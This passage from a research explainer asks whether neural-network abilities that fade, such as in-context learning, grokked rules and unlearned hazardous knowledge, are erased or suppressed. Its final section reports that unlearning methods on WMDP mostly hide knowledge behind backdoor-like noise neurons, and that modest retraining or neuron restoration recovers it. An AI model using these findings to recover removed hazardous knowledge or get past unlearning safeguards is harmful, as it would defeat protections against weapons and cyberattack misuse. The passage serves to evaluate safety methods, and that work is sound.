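The Pythia result also shows why attention patterns and ablation should be used together. One of the early heads still gave B about 50 times the typical attention at the end, but removing it along with the other two did no harm. Its attention pattern alone might have suggested that it was still in use. Ablation doesn't show whether the other heads' old mechanism is gone or only overridden by their tendency to attend to the first token. A tester could block attention to the first token and see whether the induction pattern returns.

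### Heads that change function

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found heads that appear to switch from induction to a more abstract role. These *function-vector heads* encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates. If the examples pair English words with their French translations, a head's output would represent something like "translate into French".

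They identified these heads by transplanting activity between prompts. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, then inserted it while the model read prompts in which the answers had been shuffled. A head's score was the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled examples, inserted output}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled examples})$$

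Here $y$ is the correct answer. A high score means that the head's output carries task information that the rest of the model can use, which an attention pattern can't show. In most of the models tested, adding the combined output of the highest-scoring heads restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling.

Yin and Steinhardt measured each head's function-vector score and induction score at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads from around step 16,000. Many of the heads with high function-vector scores at the end of training started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction.

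The researchers favor the explanation that induction helps these heads learn something better, after which they stop doing it. This would mean the heads have been reused. Alternatively, the heads may still contribute to induction while also doing the new job, and their induction scores fall because they now divide their attention between the two.

Yin and Steinhardt argue against the second account by pointing out that removing function-vector heads seriously damaged in-context learning even when they spared the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the top 5% to 10% for induction, so some of the removed heads may still have been doing some induction. A more direct test would be to remove the heads that changed and measure how well the model continues repeated sequences. It is also unclear whether the second-layer heads that small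 transformers reuse after in-context learning fades keep some of their old function.

### Grokking and the removal of memorised answers

*Grokking* is the clearest case of training removing an old mechanism. A network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how this happens in a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so sums wrap around to 0 after 112.

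They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). By the end, it had a *generalising circuit*, a set of connected parts that computes the answer for any pair of numbers. The circuit represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the score of each possible answer $c$ is roughly

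$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ runs over five frequencies that the network settled on during training, and $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each. When $c$ is the correct answer, every cosine equals 1 and they add up. For other answers, the waves largely cancel.

The *memorising circuit* has no such formula, because it stores answers to particular sums. But knowing the five frequencies is enough to separate the two circuits:

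- *Restricted loss* is the network's error when only the five frequencies are left in place. It measures how well the generalising circuit works by itself.
- *Excluded loss* is the error on the training sums when those frequencies are taken out. It measures how well the network can still answer from memory.

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training sums. The generalising circuit then forms while the memorising circuit is still there. In the last phase, *cleanup*, weight decay removes the memorising circuit. Accuracy on new sums jumps during cleanup, after the network has learned the general method. Before the jump, the ability to add is therefore partly in the weights but hidden by a competing mechanism, much as a suppressed capability would be.

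Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found the same phases in a network that learned to combine permutations. They also trained four more transformers on addition modulo 113. At the end of training, the networks' average excluded loss, which is their loss with the generalising circuit removed, was 9.42. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113), so without the circuit the networks did worse than guessing, even on sums that networks of this kind memorise early in training.

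That result alone shows that the memorising circuit no longer produces useful answers, but not that its weights are gone. The strong weight decay makes removal more likely. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, it substantially changes the weights after about 1,000 steps, compared with 100,000 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Parts that have no effect could survive much longer in a network trained with the weaker settings, so cleanup in grokking is a poor guide to how quickly other networks lose unused parts.

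### Ungrokking

A network can also go back from the general rule to memorisation. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this would happen if a network that had learned the rule continued training on a small enough subset of the data. They call this *ungrokking*, and the title of Li and Sreedhar's pronoun study alludes to it.

The prediction follows from weight decay, which favours whichever circuit can produce confident correct answers with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, whereas a general rule needs the same size weights however many examples there are. Below some critical number of examples, weight decay therefore favours memorising.

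Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 sums. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell close to zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The second stage added no new examples, and none of the remaining ones contradicted the rule. As the theory had predicted, the final accuracy on the other sums didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

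To see what had happened to the old circuit, the researchers split the correct answer's score into a part that fits the cosine formula and a remainder, which they attributed to memorisation. The ratio between the two changed by six orders of magnitude across subset sizes, and the cosine part was weakest in the smallest subsets. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is imperfect and tends to attribute some of the memorising circuit's work to the general circuit. It is also based only on the output, so it can't distinguish a circuit that is gone from one that is present but has no effect.

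Another result suggests that the old circuit can have a lasting effect. Networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% accuracy on subsets of 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network trained from random weights reached about the same accuracy with around 2,000. However, the networks in this comparison could still do many of the sums, so it doesn't show what remains when accuracy has fallen to zero.

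Nobody seems to have published a relearning test that would answer this question. A tester could take a fully ungrokked network, give it back all the sums, and measure how soon it recovers the rule compared with a naive model that had only ever trained on the small subset. The five frequencies would provide a second test. Varma and colleagues note that a network's starting weights typically determine which frequencies it uses, so the naive model should start from different random weights. If the ungrokked network returned to its old frequencies, that would suggest that traces of the old circuit had guided relearning.

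### What a probe can miss or add

Testers can use a probe to look for remaining information without understanding the mechanism. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) used linear probes on image classifiers that learned ten tasks in succession, each with ten kinds of object. One network's accuracy on the first task was 82.2% just after learning it and 20.8% after the tenth task. A probe trained on the final network's internal activity, using labelled images from the first task, reached 64.8%. A wider version of the network had a similar final accuracy on the first task (21.2%), but its probe reached 70.5%.

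The gap arises because the final layer, like the speech model's old German decoder, can use features only in the form it was trained on. Shuffling the features that feed into it would make the network fail completely, but a new probe trained on the shuffled features could do as well as before.

A probe can also find information that the network does not use. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the layer that first encodes the numbers contained six prominent frequencies, but later layers made significant use of only five. A probe could probably read the sixth, but that would not be evidence of how the network adds. To test whether a network uses what a probe has found, researchers can alter the network's internal activity along the direction the probe reads and see whether the output changes accordingly.

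The opposite problem is that the probe may learn the task itself. Davari and colleagues also trained a network on two tasks in a row, and its accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%. A probe on its last block of layers still reached 80.1%, but a probe on the first block reached 64.6%, slightly more than the whole network. Early layers of image classifiers mostly detect simple features such as edges, so the probe on the first block must have learned much of the classification from its own labelled examples.

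In another version of the ten-task experiment, the network learned poorly and scored only 18.6% on the first task just after training on it. A probe at the end of the run scored 39.8%. The probe can't have recovered a lost skill at that level, because the network had never performed that well. Later tasks may have improved the network's general features, and the probe was itself trained on the first task.

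Davari and colleagues compared probes before and after the later tasks, which removes some of the probe's own contribution but doesn't show how much of the final score depends on having learned the first task. A network trained only on the other nine tasks would provide a baseline for this, as Plantinga and colleagues' French-only models did for German. Training the probe on fewer examples would also give it less opportunity to learn the task itself. A low score doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the network may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

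### Why a surviving part may not restore the ability

A part that still works may be useless without the others. An induction head can't find the right position unless an earlier head has marked each position with the token before it. If the earlier head were lost, the induction head could no longer find the right position, even if it were itself unchanged. Similarly, in the pronoun model, the head that normally carries the rule partly re-formed with extra training data, but the behaviour did not return.

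Retraining time depends on the missing parts, so a surviving part doesn't always shorten it. Suppose an ability needs two parts, which a naive model learns in 600 and 400 steps, and the faded model has kept only the second. If the model has to learn the parts one after the other, the surviving part saves 400 of 1,000 steps, or 40%. If it can learn both at the same time, the missing part still takes 600 steps, so the surviving part saves nothing. Judged by retraining time, the same surviving part could therefore belong to a partly suppressed ability in one network and an erased one in another.

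A tester could measure what a surviving part contributes by retraining two copies of the later model, one unchanged and one with the part replaced by random weights of similar size. If the unchanged copy relearns the ability faster, the part may be helping. Retraining a third copy, with random weights in an unrelated part of the same layer, would show how much any such damage slows learning. In models that have been made to unlearn an ability, restoring individual neurons can show that a small change is enough to bring it back. However, finding or probing a part cannot replace testing the whole ability.

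## A worked case: in-context learning that fades in transformers

In-context learning (ICL) can fade even though the training data stay the same and ICL still gives the right answers. Researchers have swapped, frozen and retrained parts of small networks where this happens, so we can say quite precisely what remains of the ability.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied the effect with pictures of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight pictures, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed in two ways. It could find a matching picture in the input and copy its label, which is ICL, or memorise the labels of all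 1,600 characters, which is *in-weights learning* (IWL).

To test for ICL, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters for each input, so memorised labels don't help and guessing is right half the time. To test for IWL, they used inputs in which none of the eight pictures showed the character the model had to label.

An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, when ICL was still improving. Singh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the ICL test peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the IWL test slowly rose. The training loss kept falling and the network got the training inputs right, so neither measure revealed the decline in ICL. Repeated inputs can't explain the change, because the pictures could be combined in more than 10²⁷ ways and the network saw at most 1.6 billion inputs.

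The same decline occurred in networks of different depths. When the researchers replaced the pictures with word representations from LLaMA language models, ICL also declined in every case where it had formed.

### The strategy that replaces ICL

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) complicates the 2023 results, which suggested that memorisation replaces ICL. The team reproduced the rise and fall of ICL in a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no feedforward layers. Each input had only two labelled pictures of characters, from a set of 12,800, before the query, and one of the two always showed the same character as the query.

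They used four tests. Suppose that during training character X always has the label 24 and character Y the label 25. In each test, the query is a picture of X.

| Test | Labelled pictures in the input | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | X labelled 0, Y labelled 1 | Answering 0 requires the pairing given in the input |
| IWL | Two other characters with their usual labels | Answering 24 requires memory alone |
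| CIWL | Two other characters, one of them labelled 24 | Answering 24 requires memory, but the label is there to copy |
| Flip | X labelled 25, Y labelled 24 | Answering 25 means that ICL dominates, and 24 that memory does |

By the end of training, the network had memorised which label belongs to which character, but it could use this knowledge only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the input. Singh and colleagues call this strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning* (CIWL). On the CIWL test, where the network had to choose between the two labels in the input, it got 98.7% right. On the IWL test, where it had to choose among all 12,800 labels, it got 0.08% right, which is ten times the rate of guessing but still practically zero.

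ICL and CIWL coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. During this time, the Flip test score fell from near 1 toward 0 as CIWL took over.

The Flip test can't show whether ICL itself weakened, because a stronger CIWL could override an unchanged ICL. The ICL test is more informative because its labels, 0 and 1, are unrelated to the characters shown, so CIWL produces no consistent answer to compete with ICL's. Accuracy on this test also fell, which suggests that ICL did weaken.

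### How the network switches

In-context learning in this network works by induction, which takes two steps. First-layer heads add information about the preceding image to each label. Second-layer heads then find the label whose added information best matches the query image and copy that label.

CIWL uses the same second step, but at each label the first-layer heads now attend to the label itself instead of the picture before it. Singh and colleagues believe these heads learn to turn a label into a kind of typical picture of its character, so the label 24 is marked as "looks like X" whatever picture precedes it. The second-layer head can then find the right label as before. The researchers acknowledge that this translation is hard to verify directly.

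Their ablations fit this account. A second-layer head compares the query with a *key* at each position and copies a *value* from the position that matches. Accuracy on the CIWL test fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the keys, and to 59.3% when they removed its contribution to the values. It was still 95.4% when they removed the first layer's contribution to the query. The first layer therefore matters mainly for the information it writes at the label positions, which both strategies require.

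#### Swapping halves between checkpoints

To find out which layer causes the switch, Singh and colleagues combined halves of the network from different points in the same run. They first replaced the second half of every checkpoint (the second layer and the weights that turn its result into an output) with the second half from the end of training. For checkpoints after the initial stage of training, these hybrids behaved almost exactly like the originals. A first half from the peak of ICL still produced ICL when combined with a second half from a network that no longer used it.

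They also did the reverse, combining the first half from one checkpoint with second halves from later ones. The behaviour stayed as it had been at that first checkpoint, so further training of the second layer did not make ICL fade.

Putting the old first half into the final network therefore restores ICL. Earlier weights can restore an ability by supplying all of it themselves, but the old first half could not have done so, because a one-layer version of the network learned CIWL and never ICL. The final network's second layer must have contributed the matching and copying, so this part of the old mechanism still worked.

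The swaps give less precise evidence about what was lost. The first half included both the attention heads and the learned position embeddings, which a head may need to find the preceding token. Restoring the embeddings and the heads separately would show whether the loss came from changes in the embeddings, the heads, or both.

### What the surviving layer can do

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the second layer could help a network learn ICL. They trained networks on data in which the labels changed from one input to the next, so that only ICL could succeed. A network starting from random weights went a long time without improving. When the researchers gave the network the second layer from the end of the ordinary run and kept that layer fixed, the network learned ICL quickly.

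This looks like savings, but the comparison network started with no useful second layer at all. The faded network's second layer might help because it once took part in ICL, or because CIWL needs the same matching and copying anyway. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained another network on data that only CIWL could solve. They took second halves from different points in that run and repeated the experiment:

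| Source of the fixed second half | ICL on data that require it |
|---|---|
| None (the whole network starts from random weights) | Forms only after a long plateau |
| Ordinary run, after ICL faded | Forms quickly |
| CIWL-only run, before about 10 million sequences | Does not form |
| CIWL-only run, from about 10 to 32 million sequences | Forms |
| CIWL-only run, later | Does not form |

A second layer can thus support ICL without ever having been part of it. This weakens the case that the faded network retains a memory of ICL, because ordinary CIWL training can produce a second layer that is, for a while, just as usable for ICL.

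The last row suggests the opposite. The second layer from late in the CIWL-only run no longer supported ICL, but the one from the end of the ordinary run did. Perhaps the earlier period of ICL left the ordinary run's second layer more flexible. But the two runs also used different data. The input always included a picture matching the query in the ordinary run but never did in the CIWL-only run, so the second layer in the CIWL-only run could specialise in a way that makes it useless for ICL. The difference may therefore come from the later data rather than the network's history with ICL.

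#### Why ICL does not come back by itself

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues took whole networks from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on ordinary data. Networks from early in the run developed ICL and then lost it, while those in which CIWL had fully formed never developed it.

These networks never had ICL, so this result doesn't show that faded ICL is unrecoverable. The ordinary data also don't require ICL. A second method would add little to a network that already solves the task with CIWL, even if the network could learn that method in a few steps.

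A simple mathematical model in the same paper makes this clearer. It represents the parts of the network as vectors. The vector **a** stands for the first-layer part that ICL needs, **d** for the first-layer part that CIWL needs, and **b** and **c** for the second-layer parts that both use. An asterisk marks the correct value of each. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(L_{\text{ICL}} + \mu\right) L_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2$$

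where

$$L_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i b_j c_k - a_i^* b_j^* c_k^*\right)^2$$

and $L_{\text{CIWL}}$ is the same with **d** in place of **a**. The sum covers every combination of one entry from each vector, so a strategy works only if all three of its parts are right. The two strategies' losses are multiplied together, so learning either one lowers the total. The constant $\mu$ is a small error that remains even when ICL is perfect, which gives CIWL the advantage in the long run. The last term, in which $\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert$ is the length of **a**, makes it costly to keep both first-layer parts, with $\alpha$ setting the cost.

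Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which training moves **a**, leaving out constant factors:

$$\dot{\mathbf{a}} \propto L_{\text{CIWL}}\left[(\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{b}^*)(\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{c}^*)\,\mathbf{a}^* - \lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2\,\mathbf{a}\right] - \alpha\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2\,\mathbf{a}$$

At the start, **b** and **c** are random, so their products with their correct values, $\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{b}^*$ and $\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{c}^*$, are small. Almost nothing then pushes **a** toward its correct value, which causes the plateau. Once **b** and **c** are correct, the push is strong, which is why supplying a ready-made second layer speeds up ICL.

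When CIWL is complete, $L_{\text{CIWL}}$ is zero, so the expression in square brackets stops mattering and the last term shrinks **a** toward zero. In this model, the first-layer part of ICL is eventually erased while the shared parts stay intact, and the ordinary data provide no pressure to rebuild the erased part. Data that only ICL can solve would provide that pressure immediately.

The model has only four vectors, so it can't establish what happens in a transformer. But it reproduces the rise and fall of ICL, and a brief setback in the development of CIWL that the researchers later noticed in the real network too.

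In one setting, where Singh and colleagues added feedforward layers and used only five pictures of each character, ICL faded and later came back by itself during the same run. The training data supported ICL throughout, so the network may have relearned it rather than recovered an ability it had retained.

### When regularization wears ICL away

According to Singh and colleagues, the two strategies share the second layer and compete for the first layer. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) instead describe ICL and memorisation as almost independent, and say that a penalty on large weights removes ICL once the network no longer needs it.

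Their minimal model receives 100 items, each labelled +1 or −1, followed by a target item that also appears among the 100. One part of the model memorises the labels and another looks them up in the input. The model adds their scores:

$$z = z_{\text{memory}} + w\sum_{j}\frac{e^{\beta\,x_j\cdot x_{\text{target}}}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\,x_k\cdot x_{\text{target}}}}\;\ell_j$$

Here $x_j$ is an item and $\ell_j$ is its label. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply attention focuses on the matching item, and $w$ sets how much weight the retrieved label gets. ICL works when both are large.

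Once the model has acquired ICL, its loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx c\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on $w$. The quantity $c$ measures how much the memory part still gets wrong, and it falls as memorisation proceeds. Setting the derivative to zero gives the value at which the benefit of a larger $w$ balances its cost:

$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{c}{\lambda}$$

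$w$ settles at about 5.2 when $c$ is 1,000 times $\lambda$, about 1.7 when $c$ is 10 times $\lambda$, and about 0.09 when $c$ is a tenth of $\lambda$. ICL therefore shrinks gradually to almost nothing as the memory part improves. Without the penalty, $w$ never shrinks and ICL stays. Memorisation is very slow during this period because ICL already answers most inputs correctly and leaves little error to learn from, so the decline takes a long time.

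But regularization can't be the whole explanation. In the 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues saw ICL fade with no regularization, and a moderate penalty on all the weights seemed to preserve it for as long as they trained. These findings can be reconciled if the penalty's effect depends on which weights it applies to. ICL still faded when the researchers penalised only the attention layers, but it faded less when they penalised only the feedforward layers or the image encoder, where much of the memorised information probably sits. Likewise, Nguyen and Reddy saw ICL fade in their full transformer only when they penalised attention more heavily than the feedforward layers.

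What would remain of ICL in Nguyen and Reddy's model depends on whether the penalty also applies to $\beta$. The equations above penalise only $w$, so the model could stop using the retrieved label but still attend to the matching item. With $\beta = 0$, the matching item gets 1% of the attention, the same as any other item. With $\beta = 8$, it gets about 97%. If $\beta$ stayed at 8 while $w$ fell to zero, ICL would be suppressed, and retraining would only have to restore $w$, with a clear signal from the start.

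But the paper's appendix describes simulations that penalize both numbers. Once $w$ is close to zero, nothing in the data maintains $\beta$, so the ability to find the match would decay too. A tester might find ICL suppressed soon after it fades and nearly erased later. Nguyen and Reddy did not run a relearning test, so this remains a prediction from their equations.

### Keeping ICL

Several changes to training delay or prevent the loss of ICL. In the 2023 experiments, the decline was more gradual with more characters, a wider network, or moderate differences in how often each character appeared. When those differences were extreme, ICL never formed. Language has many rare words, which may be one reason large language models don't obviously lose ICL.

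Singh and colleagues got the clearest result by removing CIWL's long-run advantage. The picture in the input and the query are normally different drawings of the same character. When the researchers made them identical, ICL remained dominant in the two-layer network. ICL also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, although it had not completely faded in the ordinary 12-layer run over the same period.

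The reliability of the examples matters too. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) reports training networks on characters with only two possible labels and varying how often the labels in the input were correct. When they were always correct, the network kept using ICL even though the labels never changed and it could have memorised them. ICL might still have faded with longer training, because the training lasted for only 6.4 million inputs. In the 2023 experiments, ICL was still improving after 16 million, though the task was harder.

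Another approach is to keep destroying the information that would let the network manage without ICL. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied *structural* ICL, which works even for a word the network has never seen, much as a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "The gluck is wug" without knowing either word. They tested for structural ICL by replacing a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, with random numbers.

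In BERT language models, a probe's accuracy on such sentences rose early in training and then fell to chance. The models may still have worked out the part of speech from context. The researchers trained the probe on real words, so as the embeddings came to hold more grammatical information, the probe may have learned to rely on that and ignore the context. Training a probe on sentences with random embeddings would test this. There is better evidence that a small model Anand and colleagues trained on an artificial task stopped using context, because the model's own answers for random embeddings went from good to completely wrong.

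Resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps kept structural ICL almost perfect in the artificial task, but it stopped the model from memorising anything about particular words. Resetting them only early in training let the model use ICL for rare and new words and memorised information for common ones. A penalty on large weights, which had preserved ordinary ICL in the 2023 experiments, did not preserve structural ICL.

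#### Why prevention doesn't show latency

These methods show what makes ICL last, but not whether it remains latent in a network after it fades. A method that prevents ICL from fading might not restore it afterward. In Singh and colleagues' simple model, identical pictures correspond to $\mu = 0$. If training starts with $\mu = 0$, ICL forms first and stays. But if CIWL is already complete, the training loss is zero, so setting $\mu = 0$ changes nothing. The model therefore predicts that switching a faded network to identical pictures would not bring ICL back.

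One experiment by Anand and colleagues comes closer to restoration. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large, an already trained language model, on ordinary text for 2,000 steps while replacing about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings. After each update, they put the original embeddings back. The model became much better at completing simple logical arguments about a subject with a random embedding. When fine-tuned on the same text without the replacements, the model remained poor at this.

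The comparison shows that the random embeddings caused the improvement, but not whether they revived an old ability or taught a new one. Anand and colleagues found that another language model, Pythia-1.4B, gains and then loses structural ICL during training, but they did not show that GPT-2 ever had it. Repeating the fine-tuning on Pythia checkpoints from before and after the loss would be more informative, though it would still need a naive model as a control.

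### The missing retraining test

In the two-layer network, the second layer can still match and copy after ICL fades, but the first-layer heads no longer add information about the preceding picture to each label. ICL is therefore partly dismantled by the end of training. Whether it is also suppressed depends on how quickly the network can recover the missing step.

The direct test would be to retrain the whole faded network on data that it can solve only through ICL. Singh and colleagues' paper and its appendices don't report this test, and none has turned up in later papers. The closest experiment took only the second half from the faded network, so any trace of ICL left in the first half could not have helped.

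The paper contains a nearly ideal naive model, which the researchers trained for another purpose, to test whether CIWL depends on ICL having formed first. They trained it on the ordinary data while preventing its first-layer heads from attending to the previous token. ICL never formed, and CIWL developed on nearly the same schedule as usual. This network has the same design, data and amount of training as the faded one and ends with the same strategy, so it is a much better match than the CIWL-only network, whose data were different.

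A tester could remove the restriction, retrain both networks on the ICL-only data with several seeds, and compare how long each takes to reach a target accuracy. Plantinga and colleagues measured accuracy every 100 steps in their speech models and interpolated between the two measurements on either side of the target. The same method would work here.

Suppose a random network needs 100,000 steps to learn ICL and the faded network needs 5,000 to relearn it. Savings relative to the random network are 95%. If the naive model also needs 5,000 steps, savings relative to it are zero, and the fast recovery comes entirely from what CIWL and ICL have in common. Judged by relearning steps, ICL would be erased, even though the network could learn it easily. If the naive model needs 20,000 steps, savings relative to it are 75%, and the faded network has kept something specific to its earlier use of ICL.

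Repeating the test at later checkpoints would show whether any advantage shrinks with further training. Pairing each network's second half with a new first half, as Singh and colleagues did, could help locate the advantage. If the whole faded network relearned faster than the naive model, but its second half was no more useful than the naive model's, the remaining trace would probably be in the first half.

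A test without retraining could look for that trace directly. A first-layer head divides its attention according to a score for each position. If the label's own score is 5 points higher than the score for the picture before it, more than 99% of the attention split between the two goes to the label. The old tendency to attend to the picture could therefore remain but have almost no effect. A tester could block the heads from attending to the label itself and see whether their attention returns to the preceding picture, and whether the network starts to use ICL again. The second label in the input would be more informative than the first, which has little besides its own picture to attend to. The naive model would need the same test, because blocking the strongest option redirects attention in any network.

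Further evidence could come from checking which first-layer heads attend to the previous token during retraining. In the main run, heads 1, 4 and 7 accounted for most of this attention. When the researchers disabled those three from the start of training, ICL formed only slightly later, so other heads can perform the same function. If the faded network used heads 1, 4 and 7 again while a naive model with the same starting weights used others, the old mechanism had probably left a trace in the first layer. If both networks used the same three, the starting weights could explain why.

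## What tests of deliberate removal have found

Transformers lose in-context learning as a side effect of learning something else. In unlearning, developers deliberately try to remove knowledge from a model, usually knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system. Most unlearning so far appears to suppress the knowledge rather than erase it.

### The usual test

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. A removal method passes if it brings accuracy on WMDP close to 25% without lowering accuracy much on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions.

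Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to four language models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse and changes the weights to raise the model's error on hazardous text. Another, RMU, targets the model's internal activity. Its loss has roughly the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_{\text{hazard}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_{\text{other}}) - h_0(x_{\text{other}}) \rVert^2$$

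Here $h$ is the activity at one layer, $h_0$ is the original model's activity there, $u$ is a random direction, and $c$ sets the strength of the signal in that direction. The first term makes hazardous text produce a strong, meaningless signal. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, preserves the original activity on other text.

Before unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 69.8% of the biology questions, 44.2% of the cybersecurity questions and 66.3% of MMLU. RMU lowered these scores to 32.9%, 25.9% and 64.3%, which is close to the goal of lowering the first two without hurting MMLU. Gradient ascent lowered them to 24.7%, 26.6% and 26.9%, so the model did about as well as guessing on all three tests.

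Gradient difference, a variant of gradient ascent that also tries to preserve performance on other text, left the model with exactly the same hazardous-knowledge scores as gradient ascent. Both models correctly answered 314 of 1,273 biology questions and 528 of 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Two damaged models are unlikely to match on both counts by chance, so both had probably collapsed into choosing the same letter every time.

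A score near 25% on WMDP can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, that it still has the knowledge but no longer uses it to answer, or that it can't answer questions of any kind. Testing on MMLU detects the last case but can't distinguish between the first two.

Results for one model are also weak evidence about another. Ten of the 12 methods, including RMU, did not lower the biology score of the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

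### Knowledge behind a chance-level score

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked for knowledge that unlearned models might have kept despite low test scores. According to Infobae, they examined 23 publicly available unlearned models using WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. On the standard test, the models' accuracy had fallen toward chance, while their general performance held up.

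They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. This can reveal knowledge that the standard test misses. To reply with a letter, a model has to work out the answer and then match it to the right label, and damage to either step lowers the score. In 14 of the models, the correct text still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

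"Most" means more than half, and guessing would get a quarter of the answers right. But a model without the knowledge could do better than a quarter if correct answers tend to be longer or more carefully worded than wrong ones. The same measurement on a model that never learned the knowledge would show how much of the result comes from such clues. The other nine models may also have kept some of the knowledge.

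#### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap found that the unlearning methods that score best on the standard test work like a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular kind of input. After unlearning, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times as strongly to cybersecurity text as before, but still respond weakly to other text. Their activity adds noise that disrupts how the model calculates the answer, without removing the knowledge. One would expect RMU's loss to produce something like this, because it rewards a strong, meaningless signal on hazardous text and penalises any change on other text.

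After gradient ascent and several other methods, the model still seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it only near the output. These methods also do more damage to the model's performance on ordinary text.

In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. A few neurons can't hold the answers to hundreds of questions, so the rest of the unlearned network must have supplied most of the knowledge. The random control shows that the choice of neurons matters, but a stricter control would restore other neurons that unlearning had altered by the same amount.

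The study covered public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones, and did not test whether any of them could help someone carry out an attack. Picking the right answer from four options is much easier than producing it unprompted or using it in a plan.

Shone and Dunlap also argue that a method that erased hazardous knowledge might do badly on current tests, because that knowledge is connected to other knowledge, which would be damaged too. If so, requiring general accuracy to stay unchanged favours methods that hide knowledge over methods that remove it.

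### How much returns after retraining

Ataee and Triantafillou also retrained each unlearned model for five passes over 50 documents from the hazardous text that the unlearning had targeted. The table shows accuracy before and after this retraining for Llama 3.1 8B. The general questions here are from MMLU, excluding the subjects closest to the hazardous ones.

| Unlearning method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General |
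|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, not retrained) | 69.8% | 44.2% | 65.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% → 69.7% | 27.3% → 42.5% | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% → 69.8% | 39.3% → 45.3% | 64.1% → 65.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
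| Gradient difference | 24.7% → 27.2% | 26.6% → 24.4% | 24.0% → 25.7% |

The five methods that left the model in working order produced models that each regained at least 95% of the points they had lost. The model treated with adaptive RMU, a variant that adjusts the strength of the meaningless signal, regained the most, at 30 points averaged over the two hazardous subjects, followed by the RMU model with 27. Those two models had also lost the most points, which mostly explains the ranking, so it is no reason to think that knowledge removed by NPO or DPO was harder to recover.

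Retraining on fifty documents might have taught the models some of the answers, and Ataee and Triantafillou did not include a naive model to check this. However, three of the removal methods had hardly changed the original model, so their results serve as an unplanned control. Those models still got about 30% of the biology questions and 56% of the cybersecurity questions wrong, which left room to improve, but the same retraining changed their average accuracy by less than one point. The documents evidently taught few of the tested answers, so most of the recovery in the other models must have come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger's tests on held-out facts support the same conclusion.

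#### Broken models

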